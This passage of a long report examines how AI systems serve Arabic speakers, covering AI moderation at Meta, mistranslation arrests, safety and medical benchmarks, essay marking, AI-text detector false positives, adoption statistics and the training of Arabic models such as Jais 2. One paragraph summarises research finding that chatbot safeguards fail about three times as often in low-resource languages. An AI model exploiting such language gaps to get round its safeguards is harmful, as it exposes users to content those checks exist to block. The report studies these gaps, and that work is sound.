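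Meta began a bigger change in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta will rely less on contractors and has begun testing tools built on large language models. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*, summarising a Financial Times report, says AI will replace more than 90% of reviewers for some types of content by the end of the year.

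Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems will cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Arabic already had classifiers, so it would gain more from better accuracy than from wider coverage. There is reason to expect better accuracy, since the best language models understand written dialect far better than older software did. Meta also says it will switch only where the new system has consistently outperformed the old one in tests. But it has published no results for Arabic, let alone for the Iraqi or Algerian dialects, and an average over all languages could hide a decline in either. Sending posts to reviewers who know the dialect will also help less often, because there will be fewer reviewers.

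### Arrested for "good morning"

Machine translation has harmed people too. The Guardian reported in October 2017 that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, so the police were also at fault.

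According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word*, Instagram's automatic translation inserted the word "terrorist" into some Palestinian users' profiles in 2023. The profiles contained an ordinary Arabic phrase thanking God. Meta apologised. A frontier model today would be very unlikely to misread the phrase, but many apps and public bodies still use cheaper or older translation software. Mistranslations are most dangerous when the person acting on them can't read the original.

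### Safety tests for chatbots

Research on chatbots has mostly measured potential harms rather than documented harm to people. *AraTrust* (Alghamdi et al., 2024) has 522 human-written multiple-choice questions in Arabic on truthfulness, ethics, privacy, illegal activities, physical and mental health, unfair treatment and offensive language. A model gets a point for each acceptable answer it chooses. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, while two small Arabic-centric models, AceGPT 7B and Jais 13B, struggled to reach 60%. The developers of these two models have since released better ones, and one of the main public rankings of Arabic models now includes the test.

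A high AraTrust score shows that a model can recognise a good answer, but the model might still write a bad one in a long conversation. The questions also have no matching English version, so the score doesn't show whether a model behaves worse in Arabic than in English.

Studies that compared languages directly found that safeguards were less reliable in languages that had been tested less. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng et al. found that two OpenAI models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the result may not hold for those of 2026. Current models understand Arabic much better, so they should recognise dangerous requests more often. However, developers teach models to refuse such requests during post-training, and public Arabic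 safety data for that stage is scarce. If a gap remains, it is most likely to be in small open-weight models and in Arabic dialects.

Bias can take a different form in Arabic. Naous et al., in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024), gave models Arabic sentences to complete and compared how they treated Arab and Western names, foods and other items. The models often favoured Western items even in sentences set in an Arab context, and they linked Arab names with poverty in stories. The study does not establish how much this bias harms readers. The models tested are now old, but newer ones still learn partly from translated English.

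### Medical and legal answers

Samaan et al. (2023), in *ChatGPT's ability to comprehend and answer cirrhosis related questions in Arabic*, put 91 questions about this liver disease to ChatGPT in Arabic and English. A liver specialist fluent in both languages graded the answers. These are the grades for the Arabic ones:

| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Correct and comprehensive | 22 |
| Correct but incomplete | 44 |
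| Partly wrong or out of date | 13 |
| Completely wrong | 12 |

More than a quarter of the Arabic answers contained errors. The specialist judged 30 of the Arabic answers less accurate than the English answer to the same question, 9 more accurate and 52 about the same. The exact numbers are uncertain because the specialist was the only grader and knew which language each answer was in, but 30 against 9 is a clear difference.

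A broader comparison gave a similar result. Sallam et al. (2024), in *Language discrepancies in the performance of generative artificial intelligence models*, asked four chatbots 15 questions about infectious diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. Two bilingual experts rated the English answers "excellent" on average and the Arabic ones "above average". The ratings combined accuracy with qualities such as completeness and relevance, so a lower rating didn't necessarily mean that an answer contained a false statement.

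Companies have since replaced all the chatbots in both studies, and the gap in medical facts is probably much smaller now. Claude Fable 5.2 does almost as well in Arabic as in English on an exam that includes several medical subjects. But patients ask open questions, often in dialect and sometimes by voice. If a speech recogniser gets one word in three wrong, the errors may include the name or dose of a medicine, and the language model will then answer the wrong question. This risk is an inference from the error rates, as neither study followed patients to find out whether they acted on a bad answer.

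Legal answers are harder to compare across languages because the correct answer depends on the country. *ArabLegalEval* (2024) tests models on tasks drawn largely from Saudi legal documents, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can help a tenant in Cairo. Laws and court documents are in MSA, but models often don't know the local rules. Someone who asks about an eviction notice will probably get a better answer by naming the country and pasting in the text of the law than by asking in English.

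## What does the gap cost pupils, students and teachers?

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, reports that 46% of students in its member countries use a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn. An Arabic-speaking pupil who does the same may get a poorer explanation than an English-speaking pupil, and a teacher's software may wrongly flag the pupil for cheating. Researchers have a fair idea of how often AI tools make such mistakes in Arabic, but know much less about how much the mistakes reduce learning.

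### Two kinds of Arabic in one lesson

Arab pupils typically read a textbook in MSA, hear it explained in dialect and then sit an exam in MSA. Abo Mokh and colleagues cite studies of teachers using dialect in maths classes (1996) and science classes (2020). At university, students often have to use English or French as well.

Reading results are low even in rich Arab countries. In 2022, about 52% of 15-year-olds in the UAE reached Level 2 in the PISA reading test, compared with 74% across the OECD, according to The National (2023). Pupils at Level 2 can find the main idea in a text of moderate length. Saudi Arabia's average was 383 points in 2022 and 387 in the 2025 round, according to a table from Singapore's Ministry of Education. Level 2 begins at about 407 points, so both averages are below it.

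The UAE gained 15 points in reading and ranked first in the Arab world, according to Gulf News' *UAE among just eight participants to improve across all three assessment areas*. But many pupils there go to English-language private schools and can take the test in English, so the score is a poor guide to how well children there read Arabic.

A pupil below Level 2 will struggle with a long written explanation, however good its Arabic is. A tutor that talks would suit such pupils better, but AI for the dialects is furthest behind in speech.

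### When a tutor misreads the pupil

The help a pupil gets with maths questions typed in dialect depends heavily on the model, since small models can do far worse in Moroccan Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

A tutor has to understand a pupil's mistakes as well as solve the problem. Suppose a child answers 105 to the problem about the hens because she worked out one day's earnings and forgot to multiply by seven. A good tutor would ask how she got there, and she would explain in dialect. If the model can't interpret the Moroccan word *simana* ("week"), it can't distinguish forgetting the seven days from misreading the question. Abo Mokh and colleagues' test doesn't include such conversations.

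A model can also solve the problem in notation that the pupil doesn't recognise. Egyptian pupils write 252 as ٢٥٢, while Moroccan pupils use the same digits as in English. In much of the Middle East, school algebra runs from right to left and uses س for *x*, but schools in the Maghreb use Latin letters. Abo Mokh and colleagues scored only the final number, so a solution in the wrong notation still counted as correct.

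Foreign curricula cause a similar problem. A chatbot may explain long division correctly but use an American layout that an Iraqi examiner doesn't expect. The problem is probably worse in history and civics than in maths, because models are much less reliable on facts found mainly in local sources.

### Reading aids and missing vowels

Chatbots usually leave out the vowel marks that young readers need, though other software can add them, according to the review *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025). That software has to work out the right vowels from the sentence. The vowel at the end of a word often depends on syntax, and the small models in AraLingBench scored lowest on syntax.

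Listening to a child read aloud is harder still. If a child reads *kutiba* ("was written") where the book has *kataba* ("wrote"), an ordinary speech recogniser will write كتب either way, so the transcript won't show the mistake. A low word error rate in MSA therefore doesn't show that a program could catch such mistakes.

The program must also account for which pronunciations a teacher accepts. A child in Cairo may read قلب (*qalb*, "heart") as *'alb*, the way her family says it. To test a reading aid properly, researchers would need recordings of children reading, with teachers' judgements of each vowel.

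### Marking essays

Researchers have tested essay marking more directly. They usually compare a program's marks with a teacher's using a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

```
κ = 1 − Σ w O / Σ w E
w = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²
```

Here O is the number of essays that got mark i from the teacher and mark j from the program, E is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated, and N is the number of possible marks. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the difference between the two marks is squared, being two marks off counts four times as much as being one mark off.

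Suppose a teacher gives five essays a 2 and five a 4. A program that gives every essay a 3 is only one mark off each time, but its kappa is 0 because its marks don't separate good essays from weak ones. A second program gives eight essays the same mark as the teacher, but gives one of the weak ones a 4 and one of the good ones a 2. Its squared errors add up to 8, compared with 20 expected by chance, so its kappa is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6.

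The largest test is by Bashendy, Massoud and colleagues (2025), in *LAILA*. They collected 7,859 essays from 4,372 pupils at 24 state secondary schools in Qatar. Two Arabic teachers marked each essay for grammar, vocabulary, organisation and other qualities. Most earlier Arabic collections had fewer than 2,000 essays, while one English collection has 25,000. These are the average kappas:

| Marker | Had marked essays on the same topic | Had marked essays on other topics only |
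|---|---|---|
| AraBERT (a small Arabic model trained on the essays) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| MOOSE (a system designed for English essays, trained on the Arabic ones) | not tested | 0.60 |
| Fanar (Arabic-centric), shown five examples | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| ALLaM (Arabic-centric), shown five examples | 0.37 | 0.23 |

The two teachers agreed with each other at about 0.70. AraBERT matched that, but only after training on several hundred marked essays on the same topic. A teacher who sets a new topic won't have marked essays on it, so the last column is closer to what a school would get. Bashendy and colleagues forbid using their data for high-stakes decisions about individual pupils.

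Two other studies also found that large language models fell well short of the best marking available. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (Ghazawi and Simpson, 2025) used 2,046 exam answers from a Saudi university. The best large model reached 0.67 and a small trained one 0.88. Writing the instructions in English and leaving the essay in Arabic improved the results considerably, which puts teachers who write only Arabic at a disadvantage. *Structured Prompting for Arabic Essay Proficiency* (Al Mandhari, Pham Dinh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 195 essays from Qatar. The best agreement was 0.28, compared with about 0.72 between human markers.

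It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Arabic. Al Mandhari and colleagues list results from 0.35 to 0.59 for language models that marked English essays without special training. Fanar's 0.57 is near the top of that range, although the essays and models differ. The Arabic studies also used small or older models. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4's marks differed from an expert's by about 10 percentage points on average, with almost no bias towards high or low marks. It was marking other models' answers about Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture, so pupils' essays could be easier or harder to mark.

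### Who can switch to English?

An Arab student who reads English well could avoid some of these problems by asking in English. Switching to English makes almost no difference for a short science question to a frontier model, but it helps more with a small model or with speech. A student in Tunis may get a similar benefit from French.

A pupil who switches languages to ask about schoolwork also has to translate the terms in her textbook, then translate the answer back into MSA for her exam. If she normally types in dialect, she may do better to switch to MSA, which doesn't require a second language. Young children can't do this reliably because they are still learning MSA.

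Pupils at private schools that teach in English, and many university students, can switch to English most easily. Poorer pupils at state schools have fewer chances to learn English well, and they are also more likely to use free or small models, where switching would help most. The OECD will publish the results of its Foreign Language Assessment in April 2027, which should show more clearly how many teenagers in the participating countries could study in a foreign language (OECD, 2026).

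In Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo predicts that workers fluent in English will advance while others fall behind. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it, and models have improved a lot in Arabic since then.

### False accusations of cheating

Many schools and universities use detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. They commonly check how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector attributes to AI.

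Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, tested four commercial detectors on Arabic articles published in 2020 or earlier and on articles written by AI:

| Detector | Human articles attributed to AI | AI articles detected |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.AI | 8% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 38% | 98% |
| Isgen | 57% | 53% |
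| Smodin | 80% | 90% |

Even an 8% false positive rate is high for a school. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. Originality.AI would flag all 100, plus 72 of the 900 that students wrote themselves, so 42% of the accused students would be innocent. With ZeroGPT, the figure would be 78%.

Using a chatbot to detect AI writing instead doesn't solve the problem. In the same study, GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human writers, but it detected only 15.5% of the AI articles. Qwen3 wrongly flagged 77.5% of the human writers.

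Almohaimeed and colleagues also had language models lightly edit the human articles, as a student might do before handing in an essay. They asked for changes to 10% of the text, but some models changed much more. The second column is a rough estimate from the overlap in vocabulary that they report:

| Edited by | Words changed | Attributed to AI by Originality.AI | Attributed to AI by ZeroGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
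| Nobody | 0% | 8% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 77% | 67% |
| Mistral | 21% | 88% | 69% |

GPT-4o changed slightly fewer words than Llama did, but Originality.AI flagged GPT-4o's versions three times as often. Whether a student gets accused may therefore depend on which chatbot corrected the spelling. The commercial detectors were tested by hand on only 100 of the human articles, all from news sites and blogs, so the rates for pupils' essays could be quite different.

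Arabic speakers who write in English also risk having their work mistaken for AI writing. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences, which AI detectors can misread as signs of AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which detectors mistook for AI writing more than half of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, but almost none of the essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The exam essays were by Chinese students, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), so the test is only indirect evidence about Arabic speakers.

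Newer results vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, and the share wrongly attributed to AI ranged from 0% to 100%. When native speakers had edited the texts, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. Some commercial tools now produce very few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, though it missed almost 30% of the AI text in languages other than English.

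Some students do suffer from these errors. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes four complaints about accusations of AI use that the universities' ombudsman published in 2025. Three of the four involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld three of the four at least in part. Four selected cases can't show how common this is. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* also mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments.

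### The case that AI widens access

Arabic-speaking students may still gain more from AI than English-speaking students, who could already read English textbooks and use many free lessons online. For example, a student in Khartoum who couldn't follow an English chemistry textbook can now photograph a page and ask for an explanation in Arabic.

This can be true even if AI works worse in Arabic. As an invented example, here are two students' exam marks:

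| | Without AI | With current AI | With equally good AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking student | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Arabic-speaking student | 50 | 65 | 68 |

The second student loses three marks because AI is weaker in Arabic. But AI has also narrowed the gap between the two students from 20 marks to 13.

The strong results in Modern Standard Arabic support this case for students who read well and have access to a good model. The case is weaker for a child who needs to talk to the tutor in Moroccan Arabic. Access also doesn't guarantee learning, because a student can have a chatbot translate and summarise every chapter and remember very little.

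### What a trial would have to measure

There is little evidence on learning itself. *AI tools in Arab University English classrooms* (2026), a review, found that students and teachers had overwhelmingly positive opinions of AI, but it found relatively few controlled studies of long-term results. It also covers English classes, where the quality of an AI tool's Arabic matters less than in a physics lesson.

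Government programmes don't fill this gap yet. The UAE and Saudi Arabia made AI a school subject in the 2025–26 school year, but teaching pupils about AI is different from using AI to teach them. The 2025 PISA tests came too early to show what either programme achieved.

A British trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), suggests a better method. It involved 165 pupils at five secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted messages in a maths chat, and expert tutors could revise each one before the pupil saw it. Pupils tutored this way solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Google and the company that runs the maths platform did the study themselves and call it exploratory.

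None of the studies above measured how much less pupils learn because AI is weaker in Arabic. To do that, researchers could randomly give Arabic-speaking pupils either an AI tutor's original messages or messages that a teacher had corrected. They would do the same with English-speaking pupils, because tutors make mistakes in English too. The cost of the language gap would be

```
C = (A_corrected − A_original) − (E_corrected − E_original)
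```

where A and E are the average scores of the Arabic- and English-speaking groups. If correction raised scores from 60% to 66% in Arabic and from 64% to 66% in English, the language gap would cost four percentage points. Another group should revise as usual, without AI, to show whether an imperfect Arabic tutor is still better than none. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a British science trial with this kind of comparison group.

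The trial would have to be large. The number of pupils needed in each group to detect a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly

```
n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 60.7% and 66.2%, n is about 1,200 if each pupil answers one question. Comparing two differences, as C does, needs about twice as many pupils in each of the four groups. Longer tests would reduce the number of pupils needed, and assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils would increase it.

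Pupils should take the final test on paper, in Modern Standard Arabic, several weeks after the tutoring, so that it measures what they remember without the tutor. Researchers should report results separately for each dialect and for spoken and typed tutoring. If most of the pupils are Egyptians who type, the overall average could hide a large loss among Moroccans who speak.

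## Who uses AI less because of language?

People who get poor answers in their own language may use AI less, or not at all. In Microsoft's data for 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where the main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. But most countries in the first group are also poor, so fewer people there have a computer or an internet connection. Misra and colleagues tried to separate the effect of language from those of income, electricity, internet access and age. They attribute about 2.1 percentage points of the 11.4-point gap to language. Arabic is in the middle of their three tiers of languages.

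### Comparing similar countries

The researchers first estimated, from those four factors, how likely each country was to belong to the low-resource group. If that probability is p, a country outside the group gets a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), so the countries most like the low-resource ones count most. Here is an invented example with three comparison countries:

| Country | p | Weight | AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
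| A (poor, few people online) | 0.60 | 1.50 | 10% |
| B (slightly richer) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 13% |
| C (rich, nearly everyone online) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 40% |

The simple average is 21%, but the weighted average is 11.8% because country C gets very little weight. If 10% of people in the low-resource countries use AI, weighting shrinks the gap from 11 points to 1.8.

Misra and colleagues then fitted a regression to the weighted countries. They estimate that about 12.1% of people in the low-resource countries would use AI without the language disadvantage, instead of 10%, which is about a fifth more. They also tried three other methods:

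| Method | Gap (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and regression (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting and a separate prediction of each country's usage | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

Two of the intervals just reach zero, so under those methods the data are compatible with no language effect. The four estimates are similar, but they all come from the same countries, so they can't confirm one another. A few countries also get most of the weight, which makes the comparison only about as precise as one with 21 equally weighted countries.

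For 2024, the estimated gap was 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero. A direct test found a change of only 0.08 points between the two years, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (Schlaepfer, 2026) argues that the gap widens over time because people with better AI keep building on their advantage. That may be true, but one year of data is too little to confirm it or rule it out.

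The most important omission is education. If people in the low-resource countries have had less schooling than people in other equally rich countries, some of the 2.1 points is due to schooling rather than language.

### Which countries count as low-resource?

The study doesn't measure the effect of Arabic. It classes nearly all Arab states as mid-resource, which puts them in the comparison group. If Arabic speakers also use AI less because of their language, they lower that group's average and make the gap between it and low-resource countries look smaller than it is.

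Misra and colleagues gave each country one dominant language, which GPT-5 picked out of its entry in the CIA World Factbook. Nigeria became high-resource, presumably because of English, and Chad presumably because of French, although most people in both countries grow up speaking something else. The labels aren't consistent either. These pairs of countries share an official language but ended up on opposite sides (the figures are for AI users in the first half of 2025):

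| Official language | Classed as high-resource | Classed as low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| English | Nigeria, 8.7% | Ghana, 8.7% |
| Portuguese | Angola, 8.9% | Mozambique, 8.9% |
| French | Senegal, 12.4% | Côte d'Ivoire, 10.8% |

Nigeria and Ghana have identical figures because Microsoft had too little data on either and gave both a West African average. It used regional averages for 36 of its 147 economies. If the language study used these averages unchanged, two countries with the same average show no gap even if there is one, which pulls the overall estimate towards zero. Misclassifying countries usually has the same effect, and Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying them gave similar or larger gaps. So misclassification probably makes the language effect look too small, while the missing data on schooling may make it look too big.

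### How Microsoft counts AI users

The usage figures themselves are estimates, built mainly from Windows computers. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, start with people who use the software for at least 90 minutes a month and agree to share diagnostic data. They count how many of them visit AI services such as ChatGPT, then scale up:

```
d = a × s
m = k × d
AI users = d + m − d × m
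```

Here a is the share of these Windows users who use AI, s reflects how many people have a computer or tablet, and k is the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. The last line subtracts people who would otherwise be counted twice, once for each device.

If a is 30% and k is 1 in two countries, but s is 0.9 in the rich one and 0.3 in the poor one, the formula gives 46.7% AI users in the rich country and 17.2% in the poor one. Yet computer owners in both are equally likely to use AI. The formula therefore produces some of the strong correlation (0.83) that the paper finds between AI use and income per person.

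The method also assumes that phone users behave like computer users. In Sudan or rural Morocco, someone with only a phone is likely to have less schooling and less English than someone with a computer, so the people language holds back most are the least likely to be in the data. The paper's list of 19 AI services includes Russian, Korean and Chinese ones but none built for Arabic, so a person who used only an Arabic-centric chatbot wouldn't be counted.

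### From Abu Dhabi to Damascus

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures for individual countries. The table adds output per person and the share of AI users among people with internet access, both from the 2025 paper:

| Country | AI users, early 2025 | Among people online, early 2025 | AI users, early 2026 | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 59.4% | 59.4% | 70.1% | $49,000 |
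| Qatar | 35.7% | 35.8% | 41.8% | $80,200 |
| Jordan | 25.4% | 27.3% | 29.7% | $4,500 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23.7% | 23.7% | 29.4% | $32,100 |
| Lebanon | 24.8% | 29.4% | 27.3% | not given |
| Oman | 22.6% | 23.7% | 26.5% | $21,600 |
| Kuwait | 17.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% | $33,700 |
| Libya | 12.7% | 14.3% | 15.0% | $6,200 |
| Egypt | 12.5% | 17.0% | 14.8% | $3,500 |
| Tunisia | 12.3% | 16.8% | 13.5% | $4,000 |
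| Algeria | 11.3% | 14.5% | 13.2% | $5,400 |
| Iraq | 10.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% | $5,600 |
| Morocco | 10.5% | 11.6% | 11.7% | $3,800 |
| Syria | 6.7% | not given | 7.5% | not given |

Usage has risen further in the Gulf since then. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) reports usage of 73.3% in the UAE, 43.5% in Qatar and 31.4% in Saudi Arabia in the second quarter of 2026, compared with a world average of 18.8%.

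Yemen isn't in Microsoft's data. Microsoft lists Sudan at 7.6%, but that is an average for eight East African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda, so it is almost useless as an estimate for Sudan.

AI use is six times as common in the UAE as in Morocco, and a language that all these countries share can't explain that difference. Most people in the UAE and Qatar are foreigners, many of whom use English at work, so the high figures there are poor evidence about Arabic speakers. Dialect can't fully explain the differences between countries either. Syrians and Jordanians speak closely related varieties, but AI use is four times as common in Jordan as in Syria, and war and poverty are much more likely reasons for that gap than dialect.

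### Income, connection and schooling

Income explains part of the pattern. Most Gulf states are well ahead of North Africa in AI use, but Jordan is level with Saudi Arabia despite having about a seventh of its output per person, and Kuwait is far behind both.

Internet access accounts for much of the gap in AI use for some countries and little of it for others. In early 2025, Egypt's rate of AI use was 11.2 percentage points below Saudi Arabia's. Among people online the difference was 6.7 points, so excluding people without a connection removes about 40% of the gap. The same calculation removes only 8% of the gap for Morocco, because about nine in ten Moroccans are online. Morocco and Jordan have similar levels of internet access and fairly similar incomes, yet Jordanians are two and a half times as likely to use AI.

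A rough way to look for an effect of Arabic is to compare Arab countries with Spanish-speaking ones of similar income, since Spanish is a high-resource language. These are the medians for all the countries in the 2025 data with output per person between $3,000 and $6,500:

| Main language | Countries | AI users | AI users among people online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 7 | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 5 | 12.4% | 20.8% |

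The overall shares are nearly the same in the Arab and Spanish-speaking groups, but among people online, the Arab countries are about six points behind. Language could explain this gap, but so could differences in who is online. Fewer people are online in the Spanish-speaking group, which includes Guatemala and Honduras, and those who are may be richer and better educated than average. *Measuring AI Diffusion* found the same pattern elsewhere. In the 15 countries with the least internet access, 23% of connected people used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. Zambia and Pakistan, both classed as low-resource in the language study, reached 34% and 33%. Many of the people online there probably know English, so language could still be an obstacle for everyone else.

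Bilingual schooling makes no obvious difference to AI use in Microsoft's figures, though it ought to help. Many Moroccans, Algerians and Tunisians learn French at school, but all three countries have lower AI use than Egypt.

Data on Anthropic's chatbot Claude put them in the opposite order. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. MWN Lifestyle's *Morocco Ranks 66th Globally in Anthropic's Claude AI Usage Index* (2026) reports these positions:

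| Country | Rank in Claude use |
|---|---|
| Tunisia | 47 |
| Saudi Arabia | 64 |
| Kuwait | 65 |
| Morocco | 66 |
| Algeria | 82 |
| Egypt | 98 |

In this index, the three Maghreb countries are all ahead of Egypt, as one would expect if French helped, and Morocco is almost level with Saudi Arabia. But the index measures how much people use a single product, so a few programmers who use it all day can raise a whole country's score. Microsoft counts people instead, but guesses at phone use. Neither measure is good enough to settle whether a second language raises AI use in the Maghreb.

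### Do people come when the models improve?

If language keeps people from using AI, more of them should use it as models improve in their languages. Microsoft believes this happened in East Asia. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. In Japanese, the models' shortfall on a standard knowledge test had fallen from 20 points in 2023 to 9 in 2024. But Microsoft also mentions new government policies in Japan and better handling of images and speech across the region, and it doesn't separate their effects from the effect of better language support.

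Arabic-speaking countries haven't had a comparable surge in AI use, even though models have improved a lot in Arabic. Over the same period the share of users rose by 18% in Egypt, 17% in Jordan and 11% in Morocco, compared with 19% in the United States, where language wasn't a barrier for most people. It rose by 24% in Saudi Arabia, but the Saudi government was also spending heavily on AI. Perhaps the models' written Arabic was already good enough by early 2025, and people stay away because of problems with speech or dialect, cost, or a lack of interest.

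### People with no second option

National averages hide the most important differences, which are between people in the same country. A lawyer in Cairo who knows only Arabic but writes MSA every day loses little by using a frontier model in Arabic. A building worker who also knows only Arabic but left school at ten may lose most of the same model's benefits, because he can't comfortably write MSA or read a long answer in it.

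People who can't read need AI that works by voice. About a quarter of Moroccans aged ten and over were illiterate, according to the country's 2024 census. Speech recognition is still very unreliable in Moroccan Arabic, and probably in Sudanese Arabic too. Educated Moroccans can type in French instead, so unreliable speech recognition harms poor Moroccans far more than rich ones.

Speakers of minority languages don't appear in the country labels. Morocco and Iraq both count as mid-resource because of Arabic, including their Amazigh and Kurdish speakers. How much these people lose depends on what else they speak:

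- Most speakers of Nubian, in southern Egypt and northern Sudan, also know Arabic. They can use AI, but hardly in Nubian, which gives younger people one more reason to drop the language.
- In Iraq's Kurdistan region, schools teach mainly in Kurdish, and many younger people know little Arabic. Good Arabic models don't help them, so they depend on the models' Kurdish or on their own English.
- Many Amazigh speakers in Morocco and Algeria are bilingual, but some older people in mountain villages, especially women, speak only Amazigh and never learned to read. They would need good speech recognition in a language with very few recordings.

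This last group is probably the worst off of all, and it would barely register in a count based on Windows computers.

### Jobs and public services

The evidence on work is indirect. Anthropic found that software tasks made up 39.2% of Claude use in Egypt in November 2025, the third-highest share in the world after India and Vietnam. Programmers mostly work with English terms and documentation, so AI's weak Arabic holds them back less than other Egyptians. An accountant or shopkeeper who works in Arabic may be missing out on more, though the high share of software tasks could also just reflect Claude's popularity with programmers everywhere.

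AI's weak Arabic may protect some jobs for a while. A company can't easily replace call-centre staff in Cairo with software that misunderstands its customers. Those workers would then face automation later than workers in English-language call centres, when the software is better and cheaper.

People may have less choice about whether to use AI when they need public services. According to *UAE leads the world in AI adoption with 70% workplace usage*, from Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, the UAE government announced in April 2026 that AI agents would work across half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. A resident who reads MSA or English well may get a permit faster, but a Sudanese labourer who has trouble writing either will need a system that understands his speech, or an office where he can still talk to a clerk.

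## What would narrow the gap?

Arab countries could wait for the big AI companies to improve their models, build Arabic-centric models of their own, or pay for recordings, texts and tests that every developer can use. Waiting has worked very well for written MSA and much less well for speech. A local model gives a country more control, but it rarely stays ahead for long. Shared recordings of the dialects are probably the best use of public money, because they could improve whichever model a Sudanese labourer or a Moroccan pupil uses.

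### Waiting for the next general model

Waiting for general models to improve costs governments nothing, and it has worked well so far. In early 2026 the five best models for Arabic all came from Google and Anthropic, according to *Arabic Language*, a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92. General models can apply much of what they learn from English to Arabic, so new generations tend to get better at both. They also overtake specialised models. For example, Gemma 4 4B beats the larger Atlas-Chat-9B at maths in Moroccan Arabic.

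Companies improve the things they have data for and expect to earn money from. More English text won't help a speech recogniser handle the way people in Sanaa pronounce words. Amazon adapted its voice assistant to the Gulf first. If good speech recognition for Moroccan Arabic takes another five years, a child who starts school today will spend most of primary school without it.

### Ways to make an Arabic-centric model

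Developers can train a model from scratch or continue pretraining an existing open-weight model on Arabic text. Training from scratch lets them choose the tokeniser and all the data, but they have to teach the model everything, including English and arithmetic. Continued pretraining is cheaper because the model already has those skills. It may lose some of them if the new text is all Arabic, so developers usually mix in text like the original training data, which they call replay.

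Developers who adapt an existing model also inherit its tokeniser. They can add Arabic tokens to it, but the model has no numbers to represent the new tokens. A common solution is to start from the numbers for the pieces that each new token replaces. If the old tokeniser split كتاب (*kitab*, "book") into four letters, the new token for the whole word can start with the average of the four letters' numbers, which training then adjusts.

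Whichever way they start, developers add translated or machine-written examples where Arabic ones are scarce.

### Jais 2 from start to finish

The Jais 2 models come from an AI university in Abu Dhabi (MBZUAI), the American chip company Cerebras and the Emirati company Inception. There are two, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained from scratch. *Jais 2* describes the process in unusual detail:

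1. The team built a tokeniser with about 150,000 pieces from a sample that was 31% Arabic, 21% English and 21% French.
2. It compared mixtures of training data in 56 experiments on small models, and chose 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% maths, 10% code and 2% synthetic text. It wanted to use all of its 624 billion Arabic tokens, so the whole run came to about 2.2 trillion.
3. For the last tenth of pretraining, it doubled the share of maths to 40% and cut Arabic to 20%.
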